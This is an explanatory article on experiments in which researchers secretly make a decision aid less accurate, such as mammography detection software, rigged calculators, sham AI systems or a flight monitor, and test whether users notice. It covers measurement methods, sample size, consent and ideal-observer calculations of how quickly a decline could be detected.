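# Do people notice when a decision aid is secretly made worse?

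## What these experiments test

In a covert degradation experiment, researchers make a computer aid less accurate without telling the people who use it, then check whether anyone notices. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports such a study with 20 practitioners who read breast X-rays (mammograms) for the British screening programme. The aid was a program that marks areas of a mammogram where there may be a cancer. All 20 practitioners knew it from an earlier trial, in which it had missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set of 60 cases, it missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The researchers had picked cases on which they knew the aid failed, leaving the software unchanged, and did not tell the practitioners.

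The researchers kept the change secret because readers who knew that the program was missing more cancers might have compensated by changing their own threshold for suspicion or using the marks differently. The study would then have measured how readers respond to a warning, but a program in a clinic may well start to fail without one.

### Aids, errors and reliance

A decision aid is a tool that gives a person a cue, a recommendation or a forecast but leaves the final decision to them. Its reliability is the share of cases in which its output is correct. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) count the mammography program's output on a cancer as correct if it marks the cancer's location, even if it also marks other places. The program can therefore miss a cancer by leaving the mammogram blank or by marking only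 the wrong places. On a healthy mammogram, any mark makes the output incorrect.

When the thing to be found is rare, a program can get much worse at finding it with little change in its overall reliability. Suppose 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, and a program that used to miss three of them now misses seven. Its reliability has fallen by only four cases in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the success rate on cases where there is something to find, separately from specificity, the success rate on cases where there is nothing to find. In this example, sensitivity has dropped from 70% to 30% and specificity has not changed.

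Sensitivity and specificity mean different things for the aid and for the reader. The aid's sensitivity is the proportion of cancers it marks correctly, while the reader's is the proportion of women with cancer whom the reader recalls for further tests. The aid's specificity is the proportion of healthy cases it leaves unmarked, and the reader's is the proportion of healthy women the reader does not recall. In an earlier evaluation, the program used in the British studies had a sensitivity of around 90%, but it also made about two marks per case on average. A reader who recalled every woman with a mark on her mammogram would have recalled many healthy women. Readers were supposed to look again at each marked spot and judge for themselves what they saw.

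An accurate aid does not necessarily make its users more accurate. In the trial that preceded the 2004 study, 50 readers working without the program made 2,994 decisions about cancers and got 741 of them wrong. Alberdi and colleagues calculated in 2005 that 314 of those errors involved cancers that the program marked correctly. If the readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer, as well as all those they found unaided, their error rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. But the program made no significant difference to their sensitivity. They missed some cancers that it had marked correctly, and they also made errors with it that they had not made without it.

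A person's reliance on an aid is how far their decisions follow it. The word also has a narrower sense, which Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, take from the human factors researcher Meyer. Meyer calls it compliance when a person acts because a warning system gave a warning, and reliance only when a person holds back because it gave none. Reliance in the broad sense covers both.

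The errors that come from following an aid divide the same way. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not point to it. A commission error is making a wrong decision because the aid recommended it. In both cases the aid must have caused the error, so counting mistakes is not enough, since a person might have made the same mistake without the aid.

*Automation*, a late-1990s NASA report by the psychologist Linda Skitka, compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. On six of the 100 events, the monitor gave no alert. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other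 events, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. The study was not covert, and students made these errors even though Skitka had told them that the monitor could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

### Ways of making an aid worse

An experimenter who degrades an aid chooses what pattern of errors it makes and whether to keep the change secret. Some of the studies in this list serve only to illustrate an error pattern.

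- Cues left out: the aid is silent where it should point to something, as with the 20 missed cancers in the mammography set.
- False cues added: the aid points to something that is not there or recommends the wrong action, as with the six contradicted instructions in the flight task.
- Low reliability from the start: in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant argued for the correct answer on all four introductory trials for some participants and on none of them for others.
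- A drop partway through: in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the quality of an AI's help fell after trial 20, and the rate of good moves by the people using it went from 0.696 to 0.208 before it recovered to 0.328.
- Random output: in an experiment described in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025), a simulated AI that classified faces as real or computer-generated agreed with the participant on a random 75% of trials, whatever the face was.

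These patterns leave the user with different evidence. A mammogram with no marks from the program looks the same whether the program correctly found nothing or missed a cancer, so the reader can't detect a missing cue without finding the cancer independently or learning of it later. A false cue gives the reader something to inspect. If the aid gets worse partway through, the user can compare it with its earlier performance, but if it was poor from the start, the user can compare it only with what they expected. In these experiments, noticing means judging that the aid is less reliable than expected or than before.

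Another difficulty, shown by the experiment with faces, is that a user may have only their own opinion to check the aid against. If a participant is right about 80% of the faces, an AI that agrees with them on a random three-quarters of trials will be right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20). If the participant is guessing, the same AI will be right half the time. Both participants see the same rate of agreement. The experiment relied on frequent agreement to build the expectation that the AI was reliable, and then examined how disagreement disturbed that expectation.

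The most extreme case is the sham aid, which people believe is working although its output is random or empty. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave people word puzzles and falsely led some of them to believe that an adaptive AI was supporting them. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, this belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, and those expectations were still higher after the task. A follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), found that people who believed they had AI support gathered information faster when making decisions, whether the AI had been described favourably or unfavourably.

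The puzzle experiments give a reason to be cautious about what users report, because a favourable expectation can remain after a session in which the aid did nothing. They do not show that people tried to assess the aid and failed, because expecting to do well oneself is different from judging the tool to be good.

### Rejecting an output, noticing a decline, changing one's habits

"Did people notice?" can mean whether users reject a particular wrong output, realise that the aid has become worse, or change how they use it. Only the second is noticing in the sense just given, and the answers to the three can differ.

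A hospital pharmacy might use a program that labels every prescription "safe" or "check". About ten prescriptions a week are dangerous. The program used to mislabel one of the ten as "safe", but since a silent update it mislabels five. Anna reads every prescription herself before she looks at the label. She catches all five, assumes it was just a bad week, and thinks no worse of the program. Ben relies on the labels and lets four of the five through. When the wards call about them, he concludes that the program has got worse, but he is short of time and keeps relying on the labels. Chloe also lets four through, but hears nothing from the wards. She starts reading every prescription before she looks at the label, but only because a new supervisor asked her to.

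Anna rejected the program's wrong outputs but did not notice that it had become worse. Ben noticed the decline but did not act on it. Chloe changed how she worked without noticing anything. If an experimenter had recorded only how many dangerous prescriptions each of them caught, Anna would have seemed to be the one who noticed the decline, and Ben, the only one who did, would have seemed to trust the program most.

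Real users' stated trust in an aid can also differ from how much they rely on it. Skitka asked the students in the flight task how reliable their monitor had been. It had announced 94% of events and given correct instructions 94% of the time, but the students' average estimates were about 81% and 82%. They thought the monitor was considerably worse than it was, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2009 that an aid for reading mammograms could likewise harm readers' decisions even when the readers said they mistrusted it.

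Operators may know that an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it because they need their attention for other tasks. The 2009 paper cites this explanation, from the researchers Wickens and Dixon, in preference to calling the behaviour complacency. The choice can be reasonable. Students who had the imperfect monitor responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Continued use of an aid is therefore poor evidence that someone has failed to notice its faults.

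Anna's case also has a counterpart among mammogram readers. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) describe sessions in which researchers asked readers to think aloud. The readers often worked out an explanation for a mark they were about to dismiss, such as a shadow where tissues overlapped, and could see why a program would pick it out. When an aid produces false marks all day, dismissing one is routine. It need not lower the reader's opinion of the aid, and it is hard to see how one dismissal could show the reader that false marks had become more frequent. An experiment on noticing therefore needs to measure what people think of the aid itself, as well as count the wrong outputs they followed.

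### Human review as a safeguard

The question matters in practice because organisations often rely on human review to catch a failing system. A radiologist confirms a program's findings, for example, or an official signs off a recommendation. Even a competent reviewer who checks every case sees them one at a time, and a decline in reliability shows only across many cases. The reviewer may be good at spotting individual mistakes and still not notice that the error rate has doubled.

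European law relies on this kind of review. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, "high-risk" systems must reach users in a form that enables the people overseeing them to understand their capacities and limitations and to monitor their operation, "including in view of detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026). The requirement does not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* describes as AI embedded in regulated products.

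The same paragraph of Article 14 covers the other two questions separately. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular situation, and to decide not to use the system or to stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article requires that overseers be enabled to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not specify how large a decline they should be able to detect, or how soon.

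## Measuring whether anyone noticed

Noticing is a private judgment, so researchers have to infer it from what people decide or report. They do this in four ways. They compare people's decisions with those of another group, ask people to rate the aid's reliability repeatedly, ask afterwards whether they were suspicious, or give them a button to press when the aid seems to have got worse.

### Comparing decisions

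The comparison group can have a working aid or no aid. A group with a working aid shows how much harm the planted errors did, while an unaided group shows whether people would have been better off without the degraded aid.

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave 240 undergraduates an on-screen calculator and rigged it for half of them. One problem was to divide 6,766 by 12, and about 13% of the students with a working calculator got it wrong. Some of the students with a rigged calculator would therefore have got it wrong anyway, so counting every wrong answer in that group as a commission error would exaggerate the effect of the rigging.

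People's decisions show whether they rejected an output, but not what they concluded about the aid. A student who knows that half of 0.9 can't be more than 1 will reject a calculator's answer of 3.45, but may assume they pressed a wrong key.

### Repeated ratings

Asking people several times how reliable the aid is can show roughly when their opinion of it changed. But ratings can fall even when the aid hasn't changed. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, 64 people had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told them that an AI was adjusting the pace in half of the trials, although none of the trials used an AI. On a scale where 50 meant no difference in speed and higher numbers meant being faster with the AI, their average rating was 62 before the task and 55 after it.

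Participants' opinion of the AI's help had dropped after they had only tried it. An experimenter who made a real aid worse halfway through a session could easily mistake this kind of disappointment for noticing the change. A second group whose aid does not change, and who give ratings at the same points, would show how far ratings fall when the aid stays the same.

A low rating is not evidence that someone noticed a decline. The students in Skitka's flight task rated their monitor well below its true reliability, although its reliability had never dropped. Asking people to rate an aid every few minutes may also make them wonder why, and watch it more closely than they would at work.

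### Questions afterwards

An open question at the end of a session doesn't alert participants to the deception, but it can miss people who noticed something wrong. LaCour and colleagues ended their sessions with a box for "any feedback regarding your experience". In the first of their three studies, 20 students corrected or re-entered a rigged calculation on one problem, yet only four of the 120 students with a rigged calculator wrote in the box that they were suspicious of it. At least 16 students had therefore questioned an answer without mentioning it. They may have blamed their own typing or just wanted to leave.

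A direct question has the opposite fault. Asking "Did you notice that the program became less accurate?" reveals that it did, and some people will then remember doubts they never had. The letter experiment is an extreme case, because the researchers revealed that the AI did not exist before asking participants whether they had believed in it. Of the 64 participants, 27 said they had fully believed in it, 27 reported some suspicion and 10 said they had not believed in it.

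By their own account, more than half of the participants had doubts. But participants responded slightly faster when the AI was supposedly on, and the size of this effect did not depend on what they later said they had believed. This may be because many of the doubts began with the debriefing, though people could also have had doubts at the time and carried on as before.

The experimenter can avoid some of these problems by asking an open question first, then a specific one, and revealing the deception last. People whose aid did not change should answer the same questions, since some of them will also claim to have noticed a decline.

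In most experiments that involve deception, suspicion is a nuisance, and researchers may exclude participants who saw through the cover story. When the question is whether anyone noticed, excluding them would remove the people the researchers are trying to find.

### A failure button

A failure report is a participant's explicit signal that the aid has become worse. Participants can report this during the task by pressing a button, as they did in one experiment where the aid got worse mid-session. The time of the press shows when the participant became convinced, and a later explanation can't influence the report.

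The weakness of giving people a button to report failure is that everyone learns from the instructions that the aid might fail. This puts them on guard, and some will press the button when nothing has changed. The number of reports therefore means little unless we also know how many people with an unchanged aid pressed it.

Suppose that 60% of people with a degraded aid press the button to report a failure, compared with 40% of people whose aid stays the same. Some of the 60% would have pressed it anyway. If people who would press it for no reason are as likely to notice a failure as everyone else, then the share *n* of people with a degraded aid who noticed satisfies 0.60 = 0.40 + (1 − 0.40) × *n*, which gives *n* = 1/3. In general, if *p* is the failure-report rate among people with a degraded aid and *f* is the false-report rate, the estimate is (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

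### Rigged calculators

Calculators are useful for studying these measures because the correct answer is never in dispute and the user can always check it. Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, describes a 1980 experiment by Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt. They wired a calculator to give wrong answers and asked students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates with it. Even these people usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong. Craghead gives no figures for how many did so or how large the errors were.

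LaCour and colleagues, who do report figures, told undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. In Study 1, the rigged calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. One asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. The other was the division mentioned above, which asked for the price of a credit hour at a university, and the calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83. Half of the students saw these problems as everyday stories and half saw only the arithmetic. If a student re-entered a calculation, the calculator gave the same wrong answer.

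The researchers counted a student as suspicious of an answer if the student saw the wrong answer and typed in the right one, or entered the whole calculation at least twice. Of the 120 students with a working calculator, only two re-entered the age calculation and none re-entered the division.

Few students questioned the 15% errors, so the researchers tried larger ones in pilot studies with 61 people. Errors of 30%, 60% and 90% made little difference, but more people questioned errors of 120%, which put the grandmother's age at 114. The researchers used 120% errors in Studies 2 and 3.

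| Study | Error added | Questioned the age | Questioned the price | Reported suspicion at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20 of 94 (21%) | 8 of 109 (7%) | 4 of 120 (3%) |
| 2 | 120% | 53 of 87 (61%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 47 of 120 (39%) |
| 3, with prizes | 120% | 53 of 96 (55%) | 28 of 94 (30%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

The counts for the age and the price include only students who used the calculator on that problem. For Study 3, the percentages printed in the paper do not match its counts, so the table gives percentages calculated from the counts.

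The size of the error mattered, but mainly when students had something to compare the answer with. When LaCour and colleagues analysed the three studies together, larger errors significantly increased suspicion among students who saw the stories, but not among those who saw bare arithmetic. An answer of 114 is unremarkable for a subtraction, but clearly too high for the age of someone born in 1942. The price of a credit hour is harder to judge. With a 120% error, the calculator would have shown about 1,240 instead of 564, and most students accepted it.

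In all three studies, students who were better with numbers were more likely to question a wrong result. Each additional correct answer on a 28-question test of number skills raised the odds by about 22% in Study 1, 13% in Study 2 and 27% in Study 3 (calculated from the coefficients of the studies' statistical models). These students were no less likely than others to use the calculator.

This is compatible with the 1980 result, because being good with numbers can make people more likely to object even if most of them still don't. The tasks also differed. The earlier experimenters asked people to check their estimates with the calculator, which made the calculator's answer the standard. LaCour and colleagues didn't give their students that instruction.

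Lack of effort does not seem to explain the results. In Study 3, the researchers offered to enter the top 15% of performers in a draw for twelve $5 gift cards. Students in Study 3 scored higher on the number questions than those in the earlier studies, but they were not significantly more likely than students in Study 2 to question the rigged answers.

Students could reject an answer without noticing that the calculator was faulty. Studies 2 and 3 included two further errors, a wrong sign on −9 × −7 and an answer of 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. If students who questioned the earlier answers had concluded that the calculator was unreliable, we would expect them to be more likely to question these too. They were not significantly more likely to do so in Study 2, but they were in Study 3. Questioning an answer did not lead to a detectable drop in calculator use on the problems that followed in any of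 the studies.

The reports at the end are closer to a measure of noticing, and they rose from 3% to around 40%. This rise can't be attributed to the larger errors alone, because students in the later studies also saw four wrong answers instead of two and attended a different university. Studies 2 and 3 also had no group with a working calculator, so it's unknown how many students would have complained about one.

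### When the aid does nothing

Users may not notice that an aid is a sham, even though its output has no connection with the truth. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge called the E-meter, supposedly driven by an intelligent algorithm, appeared to show how positive or negative their writing was. It actually moved at random, with a slight bias in one direction, whenever they typed a word of more than four letters. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

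Several participants tried to test the gauge. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and took this as a sign that it understood the words. If the gauge is about as likely to rise as to fall, it will rise twice in a row about a quarter of the time. Another participant added positive words to a gloomy paragraph and saw no response, but found this "somewhat impressive". A third explained a mismatch by saying "I did not give it enough to work with".

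These people could have checked the gauge, because they knew their own mood and typing the same word ten times would have exposed it. Springer and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. That is a plausible reading of the comments, but the ratings are weaker evidence for it than they look. Since the gauge drifted either up or down, its final position would match a clearly positive or clearly negative text about half of the time. A person who saw a match and called the gauge accurate was describing what they had seen. The experiment also had no group with a working gauge, so it is unclear whether 5 out of 7 is a high rating. The researchers call it a small pilot. They knew the first four participants and changed the system after each one.

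Participants in the letter experiment had much less information to judge by. The AI was supposed to respond to their performance and to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers measured. But the pauses between letters varied at random whether the AI was "on" or "off". Participants couldn't see the electrode readings, so they could hardly have worked out that the pace was unrelated to their stress.

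Their answers about the AI also depended on the question. When they estimated how many letters out of 200 they would get or had got right, their estimates averaged 142 with the AI and 130 without it. Their actual scores were equivalent to about 180 and 179. But when the researchers asked them afterwards whether the AI had improved their performance, the average answer was close to neutral. An experimenter who had asked only for the estimates would have concluded that people mistakenly thought the AI helped, while the direct question alone might have suggested that they were undecided.

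The same researchers ran a replication online with 90 people. All of them read that the AI had made earlier users worse at the task and more stressed, and half had to answer questions about this description correctly before they could continue. Even that half expected to be faster and to do somewhat better overall with the AI, although they no longer expected to get more letters right. The replication confirms that people start out optimistic, but because nobody in it used the AI, it can't show whether they would have noticed the deception.

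In the puzzle experiments, Kosch and colleagues told some participants that the AI adapted the puzzles to their errors, and others that it adapted them to their physiology. Participants could check only the first description. Expectations rose with both, so being able to check did not by itself make people more cautious.

In these sham-aid experiments, only the 12 E-meter users clearly had a practical way to test the aid. In the letter task, nothing participants could see distinguished the sham from a working aid, so it is wrong to say they "failed to notice".

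### What a small sample can rule out

Many experiments on covert degradation are small, particularly when the participants are professionals, so it is easy to read too much into their results. The mammography study had 20 participants. If nobody in a study of that size noticed the change, the result would still be compatible with a true noticing rate of up to about 14% (the one-sided 95% limit). At that rate, the probability that all 20 people miss the change is (1 − 0.14)²⁰, or about 5%. A limit below 5% would require 59 participants, none of whom noticed, and a limit below 1% would require 299.

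Results in the middle of the range are even less precise. If four out of 10 people fail to notice, the obvious estimate is 40%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The study therefore can't show whether most people would catch the change or miss it.

Collecting more decisions from each person does not provide more answers to the question of whether the aid got worse. If 20 people each judge 60 cases, the experiment has 1,200 decisions, which may be plenty for estimating how often people follow a wrong output, but it still has only 20 answers to that question.

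Comparing two groups takes even more people. Suppose that eight out of 20 people with a degraded aid (40%) report a failure, and three out of 20 people with an unchanged aid (15%) do so. If the degradation had no effect on reports, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time (using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). Larger studies give more precise estimates. The four reports among 120 students in the first calculator study give an interval of about 1% to 8%, so reported suspicion was clearly rare there, though more students may have been suspicious without saying so.

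### Consent and debriefing

People can't fully agree in advance to a change that the experimenter has to hide from them, so researchers usually get consent to the general procedure and explain the rest afterwards. The students in the calculator studies signed a consent form at the start, and after the feedback box they received a form that explained the deception. Review boards at both universities approved the research. In the letter experiment, the researchers also asked participants to consent again once they knew the truth.

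Asking participants for consent again after telling them about the change is fairer to them, but it can bias the results if those who refuse can withdraw their data. People who missed the change may feel foolish and be more likely to withdraw. The measured share of people who noticed would then be too high.

If the first consent form mentions deception or says that the software may make mistakes, participants who see a strange answer already have an explanation for it. They may check more outputs than they normally would, and may report failures that did not happen. A vaguer statement, such as one saying that the researchers will explain some details at the end, reveals less, but people who have taken part in such studies before may guess what it means.

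When everyone gets the same form, including a group whose aid does not change, that group shows how common false reports are. But researchers would have to give different forms to different groups to measure the effect of the extra checking, since participants who are on guard may really notice more than they would at work. LaCour and colleagues do not say what their form disclosed about deception, so it is unclear whether it contributed to the suspicion that students reported.

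The harm that concealment can do depends on the task. A wrong answer about a fictional grandmother has no consequences. False feedback about a person's own state is riskier, and Springer and colleagues cite research in which false feedback about stress affected how stressful people found a difficult task. Someone who used the E-meter and never learned that it was random might go home with a wrong idea of their mood. A medical aid that has been made worse could harm patients, which is a strong reason to test it on recorded cases that nobody's treatment depends on.

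Debriefing can also make later research harder. Students may tell classmates who have not yet taken part that the aid was secretly made worse. There are fewer specialists to recruit, and a radiologist who has learned that one aid was secretly unreliable may be suspicious of the next.

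## Calculating how soon a drop could be noticed

If 20 people use a degraded aid for 60 cases and none notices, they may have been inattentive, or the 60 cases may have held too little evidence for anyone to notice. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers can calculate how soon an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence, could notice the change.

### Adding up the evidence

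Suppose an aid used to be right in 90% of cases and may have fallen to 80%, and the user learns the correct answer after every case. An error is twice as likely if the aid has become worse (20% rather than 10%), so each error doubles the odds that it has. Each correct output multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. These multipliers are called likelihood ratios.

If a user starts with even odds that an aid's error rate has risen from 10% to 20%, seeing two errors in ten cases changes the odds to 2² × (0.8/0.9)⁸, or about 1.56 to 1. That is a 61% probability that the aid has become worse, which is weak grounds for a complaint.

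Over many cases, adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. An error adds ln 2, or 0.6931, to the logarithm of the odds, and a correct output subtracts 0.1178. If the aid has fallen to 80%, the average shift per case is 0.2 × 0.6931 − 0.8 × 0.1178 = 0.0444. A certainty of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.944, so going from even odds to 95% certainty takes about 2.944 / 0.0444 = 66 cases.

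When reliability falls from *r* to *s*, the average shift per case is *s* ln(*s*/*r*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *r*)), which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the average shift is positive after a change and negative before it. A user of an unchanged aid will therefore tend to become more confident in it.

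| Fall in reliability | Average shift per case | Cases needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 89% | 0.169 | 17 |
| 90% to 80% | 0.0444 | 66 |
| 75% to 65% | 0.0247 | 120 |
| 60% to 50% | 0.0204 | 145 |
| 90% to 85% | 0.0122 | 240 |
| 80% to 20% | 0.832 | 4 |

A drop of ten percentage points in accuracy can be noticed much sooner if the aid was more accurate to begin with. A fall from 99% to 89% makes errors 11 times as common, while a fall from 60% to 50% makes them only a quarter more common. People with a mediocre aid already expect errors, and a few more could easily be bad luck. Smaller drops also take longer to notice. Halving the drop from ten points to five, starting from 90%, almost quadruples the number of cases needed.

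These figures are based on averages, and some users will see fewer errors. An aid that has fallen to 80% accuracy makes about 13 errors in 66 cases on average, but about one time in five it makes ten or fewer. With ten errors, the odds that it has become worse are only about 1.4 to 1. The figures also assume that the user starts at even odds, which makes a drop easier to detect. A user who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the aid has become worse needs about 170 cases to reach 95% certainty.

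The calculation also assumes that the user knows when the change would have happened. If the aid could get worse at any moment, a standard way to detect the change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The observer keeps a running total of the shifts, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a small change in the average of a noisy signal after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, but a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at observation 112. People who report failures face the same choice between reporting late and making false reports.

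Detection time depends on how much evidence each observation provides. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point when a language model begins to make things up, using measurements taken at every token (a word or part of a word). It estimates an average shift of about 3.5 per token, which makes the theoretical minimum delay only about 1.3 tokens if the detector may raise a false alarm once every 100 tokens on average. Someone watching an aid's accuracy fall from 90% to 80% gets about one-eightieth as much evidence from each case as the detector gets from each token.

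### When the thing to be found is rare

If an aid's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the average shift is 0.154 per case with something to find, and an ideal observer needs about 19 such cases to notice the drop. In breast screening, these would be 19 women known to have cancer, because healthy women's mammograms carry no information about sensitivity. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), screening in England found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25. At that rate, it would take about 2,100 screens to find 19 cancers.

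Relevant cases came up much more often in the mammography study with 20 practitioners, where half of the cases were cancers. If the practitioners had learned the correct answer after every case, an ideal observer in their place would have needed about 13 cancers to detect the aid's change from missing a third of cancers to missing two-thirds. Those 13 would have come up within about 25 cases, compared with about 1,400 in ordinary screening.

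Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that someone finds out about every cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google AI on mammograms from 115,973 women. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at the original screening, but 54.1% when cancers found over the next 39 months were included. The original screening had found only 876 of the 2,001 cancers in the longer count. Another 336 appeared between screenings and 789 at the next one.

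*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, published in 2023, cites an estimate that only 22% of the later cancers could have been detected in earlier images. But the delay in finding missed cancers is a particular problem when readers rely on an aid, because their omission errors would best reveal the aid's decline and are likely to be missing from the early records.

An increase in false alarms is easier to spot, since most screened women are healthy and every recall is recorded immediately. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI in the background at two screening services, without affecting patients' care. After about two weeks, they saw that it was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 6.5% in the earlier test. These rates were higher than they had intended, so they adjusted the AI's threshold. An ideal observer could detect a rise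 from 6.5% to 11.3% in about 190 screens.

Recall rates are an imperfect substitute for accuracy. They varied considerably from week to week for both the AI and the human readers, and Kelly and colleagues warn that this variation makes a real change in accuracy hard to detect. But monitoring software can pool more cases than one reader sees. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to an AI's sensitivity in simulated batches of 1,000 cases.

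### When nobody reveals the right answer

Without outcome feedback, users can only see how often the aid agrees with them. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *h*, and the aid is right with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of agreement is *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares computer vision models with people, uses this formula to show that frequent agreement can mean little. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree in 90.5% of cases even if their errors are independent.

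If a user is right 70% of the time, a fall in the aid's reliability from 90% to 70% reduces how often the user and the aid agree only from 66% to 58%. The user needs about 210 cases to detect the fall, compared with 19 if they learn the correct answers. The table shows the same fall in reliability for users of different ability.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement before | Agreement after | Cases needed (about) |
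|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 19 |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | 40 |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 85 |
| 70% | 66% | 58% | 210 |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 900 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | never |

The change in agreement is the change in the aid's reliability multiplied by 2*h* − 1. This factor is zero for a user who is guessing, so their rate of agreement with the aid stays the same however unreliable the aid becomes. The people who most need an aid are therefore the least able to notice from agreement alone that it has become worse. This fits the finding in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that, without feedback, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

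A fall in agreement does not show whether the aid's accuracy or the user's has changed. If the aid stays 90% accurate but the user gets tired and their accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, agreement falls from 66% to 58%.

Users can notice a drop sooner if they know which cases they are sure of. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall might be certain, and correct, in a third of cases and little better than guessing in the rest. If this person watches only the easy third, every disagreement is an error by the aid. They would need 19 easy cases, or about 57 cases in total, to notice the drop. This works only if the aid's accuracy has fallen as much on the easy cases as on the hard ones.

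People and aids may well find the same cases difficult, so their errors may not be independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) gives the minimum agreement as |*h* + *a* − 1| and the maximum as 1 − |*h* − *a*|. If a user is right 70% of the time and the aid is right 90% of the time, they can agree on anywhere from 60% to 80% of cases. If the aid's accuracy falls to 70%, the range widens to between 40% and 100%.

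Shared errors could therefore hide a decline completely. If the degraded aid fails on exactly the cases that the user gets wrong, the two will always agree, and the user may conclude that the aid has improved. If the aid and the user never err on the same case, agreement falls from 60% to 40%, and the ideal observer needs only about 36 cases. So an experimenter who withholds the right answers should also test people on the same cases without the aid, and record how accurate they are and which cases they get wrong.

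The formula also works only if users form their own opinion before seeing the aid's output. If they see the output first and it influences them, they will agree with it more often, whether or not it is right.

### How people learn an aid's reliability

Real users are unlikely to calculate likelihood ratios. A simple model of what they do instead is an error-correcting rule known as the delta rule. After each case, the person moves their estimate of the aid's reliability part of the way towards what just happened:

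new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a person who thinks the aid is 90% reliable lowers their estimate to 81% after an error and raises it to 91% after a correct output. *Learning to Trust* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to model how people learn what an AI's confidence scores mean.

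The estimate lags behind a change because each case closes only a fraction α of the remaining gap on average. With α = 0.03, it takes about 23 cases to close half of the gap and 76 to close 90% of it. A learning rate of 0.35 closes half of the gap in two cases but makes the estimate noisier. For an aid that stays 90% accurate, the estimate's standard deviation is about 14 percentage points, compared with 4 at the slower rate. A person who learns this fast could hardly distinguish a ten-point drop from the usual noise.

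*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, published in *Cognitive Research: Principles and Implications* in 2024, tested which rule best describes people. It reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships on a map. The students first chose one of six ship types, then saw an automated recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After learning the correct answer, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the aid was to be right next time. In seven of the eight groups, the aid's reliability changed during the session without warning.

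The researchers compared eight models, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. In seven of the eight groups, the best model was a delta rule with two learning rates. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the person reports the fast one. The average slow learning rate in each group was between 0.01 and 0.04, and the average fast rate was between 0.11 and 0.44. In the eighth group, a model based on sampling single memories scored best, but only because of one student's unusual answers.

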